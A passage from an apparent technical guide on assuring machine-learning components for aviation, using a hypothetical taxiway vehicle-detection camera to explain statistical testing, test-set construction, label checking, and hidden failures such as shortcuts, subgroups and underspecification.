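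confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

A bad system is hard to detect because it is only slightly worse than acceptable, while a good system is no better than promised.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to self-driving cars. To show at 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, the classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million, while one who is 10% confident of that needs 476 million.

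For the taxi camera, suppose the target is 1 miss in 1,000.

| Confidence before the test that the camera meets the target | Encounters without a miss for 95% confidence in the 1 in 100 limit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 569 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 70% | 232 |
| 90% | 83 |

A single miss can eliminate the saving in the last row. Suppose the assessor's floor is 1 miss in 10,000. If the camera misses one vehicle, the assessor who was 90% confident needs 539 encounters in total instead of 83, which is more than the 473 the classical test needs. The number rises because the miss is evidence against the strong belief that made the short test possible.

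The assessor should also record misses and false warnings separately. Salako and Muhammad found that an analysis that combines them can be far too optimistic once a failure has occurred. If the assessor's stated beliefs allow that a good system might never make one type of error, a single error of that type reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and further testing cannot restore it. Evidence that each type of error occurs at some small minimum rate avoids this problem.

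### What prior evidence is worth

A figure such as 90% is hard to justify. By the (n + 1)/(n + 2) formula, a team with no other evidence would need eight earlier, similar networks that all met the target of 1 miss in 1,000. Showing that each network met it takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss, or 24,000 for all eight. This would save 216 encounters on the new network, so it makes sense only if the earlier networks have already completed those 24,000 encounters in service.

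Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, propose basing the prior confidence on process evidence, including records of data preparation, training and robustness checks. But assessors still have to convert that evidence into a percentage, and two experienced assessors may choose very different ones. They should not use the test results to choose it, because those results would then count twice.

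Prior evidence may be more useful after a network has been retrained. In the self-driving example, suppose the old version has completed its 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs no more testing. At 99% confidence it needs 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million, far more than the old version needed. A vague feeling that retraining has probably improved the network therefore does little to reduce the testing required.

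For the taxi camera, 299 encounters are easy enough to run that the developers should simply use the classical test. Conservative Bayesian inference is more attractive for a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the developers have 90% prior confidence that the component meets a target a hundred times stricter, the method shortens the test from 300,000 hours to about 75,000, which justifies the effort of making a case for that confidence.

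### Reliability models for neural networks

An ordinary accuracy test tries each picture once and gives every picture the same weight. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, developed a model that also tests slight variations of the pictures and gives more weight to those that are common in use. It divides the possible inputs into small cells, chosen so that everything in a cell should have the same correct label. For each cell, the assessor estimates the probability that the next input falls in it, Opᵢ, and the share of inputs in it that the network gets wrong, λᵢ. The overall error rate is the weighted sum:

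λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the network's ordinary test error was 2.35% and the weighted estimate was 3.65%. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, the figures were 8.5% and 23.4%. The estimates were higher than the test errors because these networks often changed their answers when the pictures changed slightly. In a simpler problem with points on a square, the network was more stable, and the estimate was 0.5%, lower than the test error of 1.8%.

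The higher figures are a useful warning but may not be better predictions. The model treats all slight variations within a cell as equally likely, whereas a real camera captures particular variations, such as changes in light. For the two picture collections, Zhao and colleagues also evaluated only the most probable cells and gave no confidence limits.

Cells with no labelled picture are a more serious problem. The model labels these cells by a vote among the network's own answers. If the taxi camera fails to detect dark tugs and no labelled picture shows one, the vote will be "no vehicle", and the camera will get a perfect score for that cell. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs something better, perhaps human labellers, where a network performs very badly.

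In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues extend this method by evaluating a random sample of small regions, instead of only the most probable ones, and calculating the uncertainty from sampling. The extended method still assumes that the available data represent real use, unless the developers collect separate data on the operational profile.

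The taxi camera's developers could use the same weighted sum with a few broad conditions instead of thousands of cells. They would measure the miss rate by day and at night, then weight each rate by the share of encounters that happen at that time. They may not know those weights well either. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses teams of language-model agents, treats the operational profile as uncertain when there are few usage records. Suppose an airline has logged 18 encounters, one of them at night. If the assessor's prior opinion counts for as much as two more encounters, the estimated share at night can be from 1 in 20 to 3 in 20. With miss rates of 0.5% by day and 5% at night, the overall rate is then between 0.7% and 1.2%, so the airline cannot tell whether the camera meets its limit. Logging more encounters would largely solve this, and it takes little work because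 nobody has to check the camera's answers.

### Generalisation bounds and held-out tests

Generalisation bounds put an upper limit on the error rate using only the training data. EASA made such guarantees one of three main topics in MLEAP, a two-year research project on approving machine learning. Zhao and colleagues point out that if the error rate weights each input by its probability in use, it is the same quantity as the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508. A low enough bound could therefore replace a test.

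In practice this rarely works, even though the simple bound for M possible networks has a tighter form when the chosen network makes no errors on its n training examples. A particular network with an error rate above p has at most a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting every example right, so the chance that any of the bad ones does so is at most M(1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives approximately:

true error rate ≤ (ln M + 3) / n

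In a held-out test, which uses encounters that played no part in training, M is 1, so ln M is zero and the bound is 3/n, the same as for the failure-free test.

A bound based on the training data would still require about 2.2 billion examples to show that a network with a million weights has an error rate below 1%. Tighter bounds are possible because a trained network is often simpler than its number of weights suggests. If the developers could compress the network into 10,000 bits, using a scheme they had fixed in advance, ln M would fall to about 6,900. They would then need about 690,000 independent examples without an error, which is still over two thousand times as many as the held-out test requires. Both methods also assume that the examples come from the operational profile.

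Developers who want to try several finished networks on the same test set need a larger one, and the same formula gives its size. For ten networks, ln M is 2.3, and they need about 530 encounters without a miss instead of 299. For a hundred, they need about 760. They can then keep any network that passes, but the calculation does not cover a network they train after seeing the results.

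## Building the test set and running the tests

The sample sizes for the taxi camera are valid only if the test encounters match real use, are new to the network and have correct labels. A collection of taxiway recordings won't meet these conditions by default, so the developers have to make sure the test set does before they count any misses.

### Turning the operating domain into declared conditions

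The developers start by listing the conditions they will record for every encounter. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) lists them for a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible, only one runway may be in position for landing, and it must be clear daylight. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) sets numeric limits for a public collection of runway images. The aircraft must be between 280 and 6,000 metres from the runway, and may bank up to 30 degrees at the farthest distance but only 10 at the nearest.

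A list for the taxi camera might look like this, with invented shares that would in practice come from airport position records.

| Condition | Categories | Share of real encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Day; dusk or dawn; night | 55%; 5%; 40% |
| Weather | Dry; rain; snow | 85%; 13%; 2% |
| Distance when the vehicle appears | Under 60 m; 60–120 m; 120–200 m | 10%; 30%; 60% |
| Vehicle | Car or van; tug; fuel truck; other | 45%; 35%; 15%; 5% |

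These categories have 108 combinations, so a test of 299 encounters averages fewer than three per combination, and many combinations will be missing.

Recording some encounters just outside the declared limits is also useful. Bougacha and colleagues labelled 8,178 runways that were slightly outside their declared ranges. A detector trained only on runways inside the ranges still found more than half of them, and one trained on runways both inside and outside found 95%. A network therefore does not suddenly stop working at the declared limits, and the developers should measure what happens beyond them.

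### Sampling to the operational profile

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, recommend taking the target mix of conditions from real records if they exist, then from simulation, then from a physical assumption, and from expert opinion only if nothing better is available. They then measure how far the data are from the target with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

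D = Σ P ln(P/Q)

Here P is a category's share in real use and Q is its share in the test data. If 40% of real encounters but 2% of test encounters are at night, D is about 0.90. Raising the test share to 35% lowers D to about 0.005. Stefani and colleagues rate values below 0.05 as excellent and values of 0.5 or more as a failure, although EASA sets no thresholds.

In a trial of this method on simulated encounters between aircraft, the data filled about 90% of the altitude categories but scored 1.04, because most of the encounters were at nearly equal altitudes and the target was much broader. Good coverage therefore doesn't guarantee the right proportions. But the target was an expert assumption, so it could be at fault instead of the data. The same altitude data scored well on a second measure, Cramér's V, so developers should choose the measure and threshold before they see the result.

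EASA suggests the chi-squared test, among others, but Stefani and colleagues found it useless on their 1.97 million rows, because in a data set that large it rejects even trivial differences. The taxi camera's test set is small enough for the test to be usable, although the result still depends on the set's size. If 35% of encounters are at night instead of 40%, a set of 300 passes and a set of 3,000 fails. All these checks cover one condition at a time, so a test set with the right proportions of night and rain would pass even if it had no rainy nights. Stefani and colleagues leave combinations to a separate check.

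### Adding rare cases and reweighting them

Suppose that tugs on rainy nights make up 2% of real encounters. A representative test of 473 encounters, which allows one miss, contains about 9 of them. To learn more about these encounters, the developers add 91 more, for a total of 100. The camera misses 5 of these 100 and 1 of the other 464.

The raw miss rate is 6 in 564, or 1.1%, which is above the limit. But the test set now contains far too many tugs on rainy nights, so the developers weight each group by its share of real use:

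0.02 × 5/100 + 0.98 × 1/464 ≈ 0.3%

This is a better estimate of the overall rate, but the developers should use only the original 473 encounters to decide whether the camera passes, because the sample-size formula doesn't apply to weighted counts. If all 5 misses were among the added encounters, the camera passes. The developers have also learned that it misses about 1 tug in 20 on rainy nights, so they can retrain it or exclude those conditions from its approved use.

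### What MLEAP found about data

EASA's MLEAP project looked for ways to show that data are complete (they cover the whole operating domain) and representative (they have the right proportions). In the *MLEAP Final Report*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues drew on over 80 sources and identified more than fifteen factors that affect these properties. They tried the most promising methods on small practice data sets, then on larger ones, and finally on aviation tasks that included inspecting aircraft for damage and avoiding collisions between drones.

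No method isolated even a few of the factors. Galibert and colleagues call the results "fuzzy" and say that experts must analyse them rigorously, although the methods help to organise an assessment. Methods that suited tables of numbers did not always suit images, and the speech experiments gave no useful results. The researchers recommend specifying the data in advance from the operating domain, then using the trained network's errors to find what the data lacks.

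An assessor can therefore reasonably ask the taxi camera's developers for the list of conditions, the number of encounters in each category and the reasons for any gaps, but not for a single completeness score. EASA used MLEAP's first findings in its 2024 concept paper.

### Keeping the test data independent of training

The taxi camera's developers should split their pictures by airport, so that no airport supplies both training and test data. Bougacha and colleagues did this, reserving about half of the 260 airports for testing. If the developers shuffled all the pictures and set some aside, two frames of the same truck taken a second apart could end up in the training and test data, making the test too easy. They should also check whether the same distinctive vehicles appear at both groups of airports.

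Simulated images raise a similar problem. When Bougacha and colleagues trained a detector only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane, it did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from every other source. A good result in the simulator that supplied the training images is therefore weak evidence that the detector will work on real taxiways.

The developers also need rules for discarding bad recordings, and should write them before running the network. Bougacha and colleagues had to discard many images with defects such as missing runway markings. If the camera's developers discard "unclear" recordings after seeing what the camera missed, they may remove the encounters that are hard for the camera to detect.

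### Checking the labels

Even well-known data sets have many missing labels. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four photo data sets used to compare object detectors. Experts who checked samples found that the original labels left out 11% of the visible objects in the best data set and 42% in the worst, KITTI, a set of street scenes. The KITTI figure includes areas that the original labellers deliberately marked as unimportant. Most of the missing objects were small, partly hidden or crowded together. A truck at 200 metres is only about 20 pixels wide, so it is the kind of object that labellers overlook.

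In the new procedure, people marked every possible object in three rounds, seeing the earlier marks and adding what was missing. Others drew a box around each object, and at least 11 people then decided what it was. This reduced the omissions to between 4% and 12%, which is still high for a test with a limit of 1 miss in 100. Penquitt and colleagues also found that people are sometimes biased towards accepting a suggested answer, so the people labelling the taxi camera's images should not see its detections.

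Correcting the labels changed the detectors' scores but mostly not their ranking. Poor labels may therefore be good enough for choosing between two networks, but the taxi camera has to meet an absolute limit. Software that searches for label errors finds only some of them. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), it missed up to 66% of the recoverable omissions. Position records from the vehicles avoid most of this problem, which is a strong reason to pay for the recorders.

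### Choosing which recordings to label

Aircraft can record far more encounters than people can label, so researchers have developed ways to pick the ones most likely to reveal faults. The simplest need only the network's output scores. DeepGini, for example, calculates 1 − Σp², where p is the probability the network gives to each possible answer. If the taxi camera's network gives a vehicle a probability of 0.5, the result is 0.5, and if it gives 0.99, the result is about 0.02. A higher result means the network is less certain, so the developers label the recordings with the highest results first.

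Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DeepGD*, also select pictures that are as different from each other as possible, so that they don't all reveal the same fault. They counted each group of similar errors as one fault. In a test on CIFAR-10, where 100 pictures could reveal at most 100 faults, DeepGD's selection revealed 59, DeepGini's 54 and a random selection 14. Methods that measure neuron coverage, which requires access to the network's internals, revealed only 11 to 21. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026), which compared a new method with 22 others, also found that coverage-based methods performed poorly.

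Some internal information does help. *CAFD* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026) combined output scores with the network's activations and descriptions of the pictures from a second AI model. With a budget of 1% of the test pictures, its fault detection rate on the large ImageNet collection was 81%, compared with 76% for DeepGini. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 75% for CAFD and 61% for DeepGini. Part of that gain may come from the descriptions instead of the activations. For a Level D component, the output scores alone look good enough.

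*AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when to stop labelling. If labelling a recording costs €5 and finding a new fault is worth €200, the rule is to stop when fewer than 1 recording in 40 is likely to reveal a new fault. In the paper's experiments, this kind of rule found 65–84% of the faults with 9–31% of the labelling budget, so the developers would still miss a sizeable minority.

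If the network is confident that a dark tug is empty taxiway, an uncertainty score puts that recording near the bottom of the list, so the developers should label some random recordings as well. The developers also can't count the selected encounters towards the 299, because they chose those encounters for being difficult. *DeepSample* (2024) describes ways to find failures while keeping the accuracy estimate unbiased. For example, if the developers label half of the uncertain recordings and a twentieth of the others, both at random, each miss counts as 2 among the uncertain recordings and 20 among the others.

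### Running the tests

With the test set ready, the developers freeze the network and carry out four kinds of run.

| Run | What a failure looks like | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Normal range | More misses or false warnings than the plan allows | Find the cause, retrain and test on new encounters |
| Abnormal range | The camera stops detecting vehicles but the fault light stays off | Improve fault detection or narrow the approved use |
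| Label-free | A harmless change to the picture changes the warning | Check both pictures and collect more like them for training |
| Aircraft's computer | A warning differs from the earlier run or arrives late | Correct the conversion or the timing and repeat the run |

For the normal-range run, the developers should collect a second representative set at the same time as the first and leave it unopened. If the camera fails the run, they can then use the first set to find out why and the second to test the retrained network, without waiting months for new recordings.

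The abnormal-range run covers blur, glare and sensor faults. The developers can easily add blur with software, keep the original labels, and increase the blur in steps to find where the miss rate starts to rise. Glare is harder to imitate, so recordings with a low sun are better. A frozen image is particularly dangerous because the network keeps processing an old picture of an empty taxiway and never gives a warning. The test must therefore check the fault light as well as the network's output.

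### Checks that need no labels

Developers can also use metamorphic testing to find faults without knowing the correct output. They change the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then check for that effect. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) gives the example of a program whose output should double when its input doubles. If it doesn't, something is wrong. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) includes a rule for detectors: adding a separate region to an image must not make the detector miss anything it detected before.

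The taxi camera should still warn about a truck when the image is mirrored or slightly darkened, and adding a second truck should not stop it from detecting the first. The developers can run such checks on thousands of unlabelled recordings, which makes them a practical way to sample the stability that EASA asks for. The change must be harmless, however, so darkening a night picture until a person can't see the truck is not a valid test of stability.

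A consistent mistake passes these checks. If the camera misses a dark tug in both the original and the mirror image, the outputs agree and the test passes. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) measured how often this happens with language models. In about 27% of cases, the original answer was wrong but the check passed, and in about 10% it was wrong and the check failed, so the checks caught only about a quarter of the wrong answers. In another 11% of cases, the check failed although the original answer was right, but some of these failures may be real faults that appeared only after the change. The figures for a camera could be different, but the developers can't use a high pass rate as evidence of a low miss rate.

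### The final run on the aircraft's computer

Developers usually test a network on a desktop computer and then convert it to run on the aircraft. The conversion may round the weights to fewer digits, which can move a vehicle's score from just above the warning threshold to just below it. The aircraft's computer may also be slower. At 10 frames a second, it must process each frame within 100 milliseconds to keep up.

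The developers should first compare the two versions on old recordings and correct any differences. Then they replay the test encounters through the complete system, including the filter that follows the network. If any results differ from the desktop run, the camera passes or fails on the results from the aircraft's version, because that is the version the pilots will rely on.

### The Runway Sign Classifier

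Two published projects show how much of this procedure teams have carried out at Level D. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, describes a prototype from the Technical University of Munich and NASA that detects airport signs in camera images so that a system can read them aloud to taxiing pilots. The team assigned it Level D because the pilots can still see the signs. *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications Part II* (Schumann, 2022) also presents a Level C version.

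The system had to detect signs up to 75 metres away in normal light and clear visibility, with what the team called a precision of at least 95%. The team used a flight simulator to create pictures at four airports in various weather and at various times of day. They selected 500, shuffled them and used 55% for training, 15% for tuning and 30% for testing. They also labelled about 50 real frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. Each test picture was in a folder named after the requirement it tested, so reviewers could easily see that every requirement had a test.

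A detection counted as correct if the network identified the type of sign and its box overlapped the true box by more than half. The network at first did worse on the test pictures than on the tuning pictures. The team traced many of the errors to missing training examples and inaccurate boxes, fixed these problems and retrained the network until it passed. Its final score on the simulated and real test pictures combined was above 99%.

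This shows that the workflow is practical, which was the aim, but several things remain open:

- **Independence:** the team used the test failures to improve the network, so the test pictures were no longer new. Random shuffling could also put the same sign in both the training and test data.
- **False detections:** "precision" here means correct detections divided by true signs, which others call recall. It doesn't count boxes drawn where there is no sign.
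- **Real-world performance:** even 50 independent real frames without an error would not show 95% performance at 95% confidence, which takes 59. The team later used these frames for more training.
- **Hardware:** all the tests ran on an ordinary PC, without the aircraft's camera or computer.

The rule for abnormal pictures is also too lenient. If a sign was in poor light, the network passed by detecting it correctly or by reporting nothing. If there was no sign, reporting nothing was correct. A network that never reports anything would therefore score 100% on the robustness test. The taxi camera's developers should allow the network to report nothing in bad conditions only if the fault light comes on.

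### Air Sight

*Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) assesses Air Sight, a detector that identifies military and civilian vehicles for the crews of surveillance aircraft. Air Sight uses a frozen YOLOv8, a widely used type of network. The team combined automatic tests with human reviews and scored each part of the project out of 100.

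| Process | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 78.2 | 30% |
| Verification and validation | 90.0 | 35% |
| Quality assurance | 52.5 | 20% |
| Configuration management | 61.5 | 15% |
| Total | 74.7 | |

The total counts as "moderate assurance", and Sridhar and colleagues conclude that Air Sight meets the criteria for Level D. The score for quality assurance was low because monitoring after approval was weak and users had difficulty interpreting the system's decisions when situations changed quickly.

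They also added random noise to the pictures. The network then had a precision of 79%, meaning about a fifth of its detections were wrong, and a recall of 75%, meaning it missed a quarter of the objects. They describe the loss of performance as minimal but don't give the figures without noise, so readers can't tell how much of the error the noise caused. Some of the data also lacked records of lighting and weather, so nobody can check whether the pictures match the operational profile or work out the miss rate at night.

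A more basic weakness of the scoring system is that good documentation can make up for poor detection. The network's measured performance accounts for less than 9% of the total score. If its performance score fell from 95 to 50, the total would drop only to about 71, which still counts as moderate assurance. The taxi camera should have to meet the limits on misses and false warnings whatever its total score.

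## Failures that accurate outputs can hide

Suppose the taxi camera's developers replayed 3,000 encounters in the same proportions as real use, and the camera missed 15. It passed, because a test of that size can allow up to 20 misses and still show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below the limit of 1 in 100. But that rate is an average over this mix of conditions, and the frozen network may contain faults that the average conceals. A different output test would find some of them with little effort, but no amount of testing would find others.

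### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the data but is not what the component should detect. Shortcuts arise because the training algorithm changes the weights only to reduce the error on the training pictures. Suppose 99 of every 100 vehicles in those pictures have a flashing amber beacon, and nothing else on the taxiway does. The algorithm can then remove nearly all the error with a few units that respond to bright amber spots. The shape of a fuel truck is harder to learn because it changes with distance and angle, and learning it would help with only 1 vehicle in 100.

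In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two US hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the X-rays from one system and 1.2% of those from the other, so a network could do well just by recognising the hospital system. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a random X-ray with the disease a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, while sorting the X-rays only by hospital system gave 0.861.

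The network trained on both hospital systems scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. To check the explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When it was equally common at both, the network did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on those from the training hospitals. When it was ten times more common at one, the shortcut raised the score on the ordinary test, which used X-rays from the training hospitals, but not the score on X-rays from Indiana.

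Testing at new sites therefore helps, and the taxi camera's developers already do it by splitting their data by airport, but it can miss shortcuts that also work at the new sites. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way as several published COVID-19 detectors and found that these networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Some of the remaining performance could have come from shortcuts, such as how the patient was positioned, because those cues worked at the new hospitals too. Similarly, if every airport in the camera's test set requires beacons, testing at more of them will not reveal that the network depends on beacons.

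A stronger test changes only the suspected cue. DeGrave and colleagues took an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without, and swapped the small letters that mark left and right. The new marker multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 for the X-ray without it by about a million, a larger effect than all but a handful of 1,000 random patches of the same size had. They conclude that hospitals should not use such networks without methods for explaining them. Their experiment only partly supports this. They used heat maps of influential pixels to find a cue to test, but the swap itself needed only inputs and outputs, and an engineer who knows taxiways could think of testing beacons without a heat map.

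Newer networks still have this problem. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*, examined nine networks that compare satellite pictures from before and after a disaster and grade the damage to each building. Damage usually comes in clusters, so the state of the neighbouring buildings is a good clue to a building's own damage. The networks graded 94–96% of buildings correctly when most of the neighbours had the same level of damage, but missed between a third and a half of the damaged buildings that stood among mostly intact ones.

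Those buildings might just have been harder to judge. To rule this out, Guo and colleagues moved 500 damaged buildings into intact neighbourhoods and 500 intact buildings into damaged ones, without changing the buildings' pixels. They ran this test on seven of the networks and reported the results for disasters other than floods.

| Building | New surroundings | Share the networks called damaged |
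|---|---|---|
| Damaged | Intact | 11–23% |
| Intact | Heavily damaged | 73–87% |

The table shows how strongly the networks relied on the surroundings, but it is a poor guide to how often they would fail in use. The networks detected 50–68% of the real damaged buildings in intact surroundings, a much higher share than they detected of the buildings that the researchers had moved. For floods, the surroundings are legitimate evidence, because the official scale defines flood damage partly by the water around a building. Developers therefore have to know what the label means before they can call a cue a shortcut.

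Guo and colleagues also tested an earlier remedy, retraining a network on artificial pictures of single damaged buildings. The retrained network found 88% of the damaged buildings in such pictures, but did no better on real buildings that differed from their neighbours. Developers who use edited pictures to find a shortcut, and then train on similar edits, should therefore not rely on the same test to show that they have fixed it.

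*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) studied a case close to the taxi camera, a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. From some starting points, a marking on the runway led the network to steer the simulated aircraft off the edge. When the researchers covered the marking in the images, the aircraft stayed on the runway.

A good output test for the taxi camera would use footage of the same vehicles with their beacons on and off, by day and at night, and of a beacon on a pole with no vehicle nearby. A network that warns about the pole but misses a truck with its beacon off has learned to use the beacon as a shortcut. Real recordings are better than edited ones because the editing may affect the network. However, somebody has to suspect the beacon before they can design this test. Internal methods might suggest cues that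 nobody has thought of, although *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shortcuts are spread through the whole network, not confined to one layer.

### Hidden subgroups

A hidden subgroup is a set of inputs with a high error rate that nobody has labelled as a group. Suppose vehicles with their beacons off make up 1% of encounters and the camera misses 40% of them, while it misses only 0.1% of the rest. The 15 misses in the large test would then typically divide like this:

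| Vehicle's beacon | Encounters | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 2,970 | 3 | 0.1% |
| Off | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| All | 3,000 | 15 | 0.5% |

The camera meets the requirement even though 12 of its 15 misses are in 1% of the encounters, because the requirement limits only the average miss rate.

The overall limit does restrict how bad a subgroup can be, because its share of encounters multiplied by its miss rate cannot exceed the total:

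subgroup's share × subgroup's miss rate ≤ overall miss rate

If the camera misses at most 1% of vehicles overall, it could still miss up to 10% of the vehicles in a subgroup that makes up 10% of encounters, up to half in one that makes up 2%, and all of them in one that makes up 1% or less.

As with night taxiing, the result depends on the mix of cases. At an airport where 20% of vehicles have their beacons off, the same camera would miss about 8% of vehicles, eight times the limit. The mix can vary this much in practice. In the satellite test data, 10% of the damaged buildings outside flood areas stood among mostly intact ones, compared with 43% in the Turkish town of İslahiye after the 2023 earthquakes.

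It is hard to know what to record, but if the developers had recorded whether each beacon was on, they would have found the problem without testing any more encounters. Twelve misses in 30 give a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 59% for the subgroup's miss rate, so chance cannot explain the result.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) compares three ways of finding such subgroups. In one, an expert lists the important subgroups in advance and labels them in the test data. This method showed that a network for detecting broken hips found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. However, the list is limited by the expert's knowledge, and new treatments or diseases can make it out of date.

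Another way to find these failures is to look for a pattern in the errors. A radiologist did this with a network that detects collapsed lungs and noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube that doctors use to treat the condition. The network had an AUC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall figure was fairly high because 80% of the cases in the test had drains. The network therefore did worse on untreated patients, who most needed to be found because a collapsed lung can be fatal without treatment.

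Looking through the errors would also work well for the taxi camera, because an engineer who watches 15 recordings and sees that the beacon is off in 12 of them will notice the pattern. It works less well after a small test. A test of 299 encounters contains about three vehicles with their beacons off, and this camera has a 22% chance of completing it without a miss. The developers would then have no errors to examine for signs of the fault.

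Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also used a computer to cluster the test images and looked for clusters with many errors. Among collapsed-lung cases, 17% of those in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, which would have been a strong hint that the network did worse on cases without drains. On a collection of limb X-rays, the clusters hardly separated the known subgroups. The method used values from inside the network, so it is not purely an output test.

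More recent tools need only the pictures and the detector's errors. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses AI models to suggest descriptions of difficult cases, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. It then scores how well each object matches a description and keeps the description if errors become more common as the match improves. On a benchmark of object-detection failures, about 7 in 10 of the method's top-ranked examples were correct, compared with 6 in 10 for the best earlier method. Experts had defined all the benchmark's failure patterns in advance, so the score does not show how well the method finds patterns that nobody expected.

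Existing records cannot replace such a search. Both *Beyond Metadata* (2026) and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) point out that medical networks may fail on groups that nothing in the patient data identifies, such as pictures with a particular technical quality. The camera's table has the same limitation, because it covers light, weather, distance and vehicle type but not beacons.

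Once the developers suspect a subgroup, they can choose what miss rate to test it against. Showing that the camera misses at most 1% of vehicles with their beacons off takes 299 such encounters without a miss. Waiting for these to occur naturally would take about 30,000 encounters in total, but drivers could switch off their beacons on purpose instead. A looser limit of 10% takes 29 encounters without a miss for each subgroup. Applying that limit to all 108 combinations in the camera's table would take about 3,100 encounters, not many more than the large test, although some combinations would be hard to find.

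A team that checks many subgroups will also see some apparent problems by chance. If the camera's true miss rate for vehicles were 0.5% in every group, about 14 of 100 groups with 30 encounters each would contain at least one miss, and about 1 would contain two or more. A single miss in a group therefore justifies collecting more encounters of that kind but not retraining the network.

### Underspecification

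Training starts from random weights, so developers can get a different network each time they run it. These networks usually do about equally well on the test data. Training is underspecified if they behave differently in conditions that the test did not cover. Their behaviour in those conditions then depends partly on the random starting weights, because the data do not determine it.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed. They then tested all 50 networks on ordinary pictures and on heavily distorted versions of them.

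| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |

As expected, distortion made all 50 networks worse. More importantly, the spread between networks was 24 times as large on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. A network's score on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its rank on distorted ones, so picking the network with the best normal test score would not have helped.

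The effect was weaker on natural photographs with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints, where the standard deviation was 0.2 points. The networks had similar average scores on these photographs but made different mistakes. Any two of them disagreed on about half of the unusual photographs, compared with a quarter of the ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Larger networks trained on far more data were more accurate, but they still varied much more under some distortions than on the normal test.

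D'Amour and colleagues found something similar in networks that detect eye disease in people with diabetes. Ten networks that differed only in the random start of their final training stage performed about equally well on pictures from familiar types of camera. Their performance varied more on pictures from a type of camera that wasn't used in training (p = 0.007 for the difference in spread). That sample was small (287 pictures), but real products will encounter new camera models.

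A high overall score can also hide a particular weakness when networks of different designs are compared. The satellite network with the best overall score ranked fifth of nine on buildings that differed from their neighbours.

Underspecification matters less for a frozen network than these results may suggest. The taxi camera's developers have to justify one network, not the whole family that training could have produced, and an encounter test measures that network directly. But the test can miss failures in conditions it rarely includes. If 2% of encounters are in snow, a test of 473 encounters contains about nine in snow. A network that misses 1% of vehicles in snow has a 91% chance of detecting all nine. One that misses 10% still has a 39% chance, so the developers could easily choose the worse network without knowing it.

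Better output tests can deal with most of this. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check specific behaviour that the normal test does not. The camera's developers could train ten networks, run each on extra recordings with snow, glare and unfamiliar camera lenses, and choose one based on the results. They could also run all ten on unlabelled recordings and look for disagreements, since the training data evidently did not determine the answer there. They must repeat the stress tests after any retraining, even if the new network has the same miss rate as the old one.

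### Confident errors on unfamiliar pictures

The camera's requirement applies only inside its operating domain. A network could therefore meet it in full and still miss every vehicle in thick fog. This would be less serious if the network's score showed that the picture was unfamiliar, but an ordinary network has no separate output for that. It calculates a weighted sum z from the values in its last layer and converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

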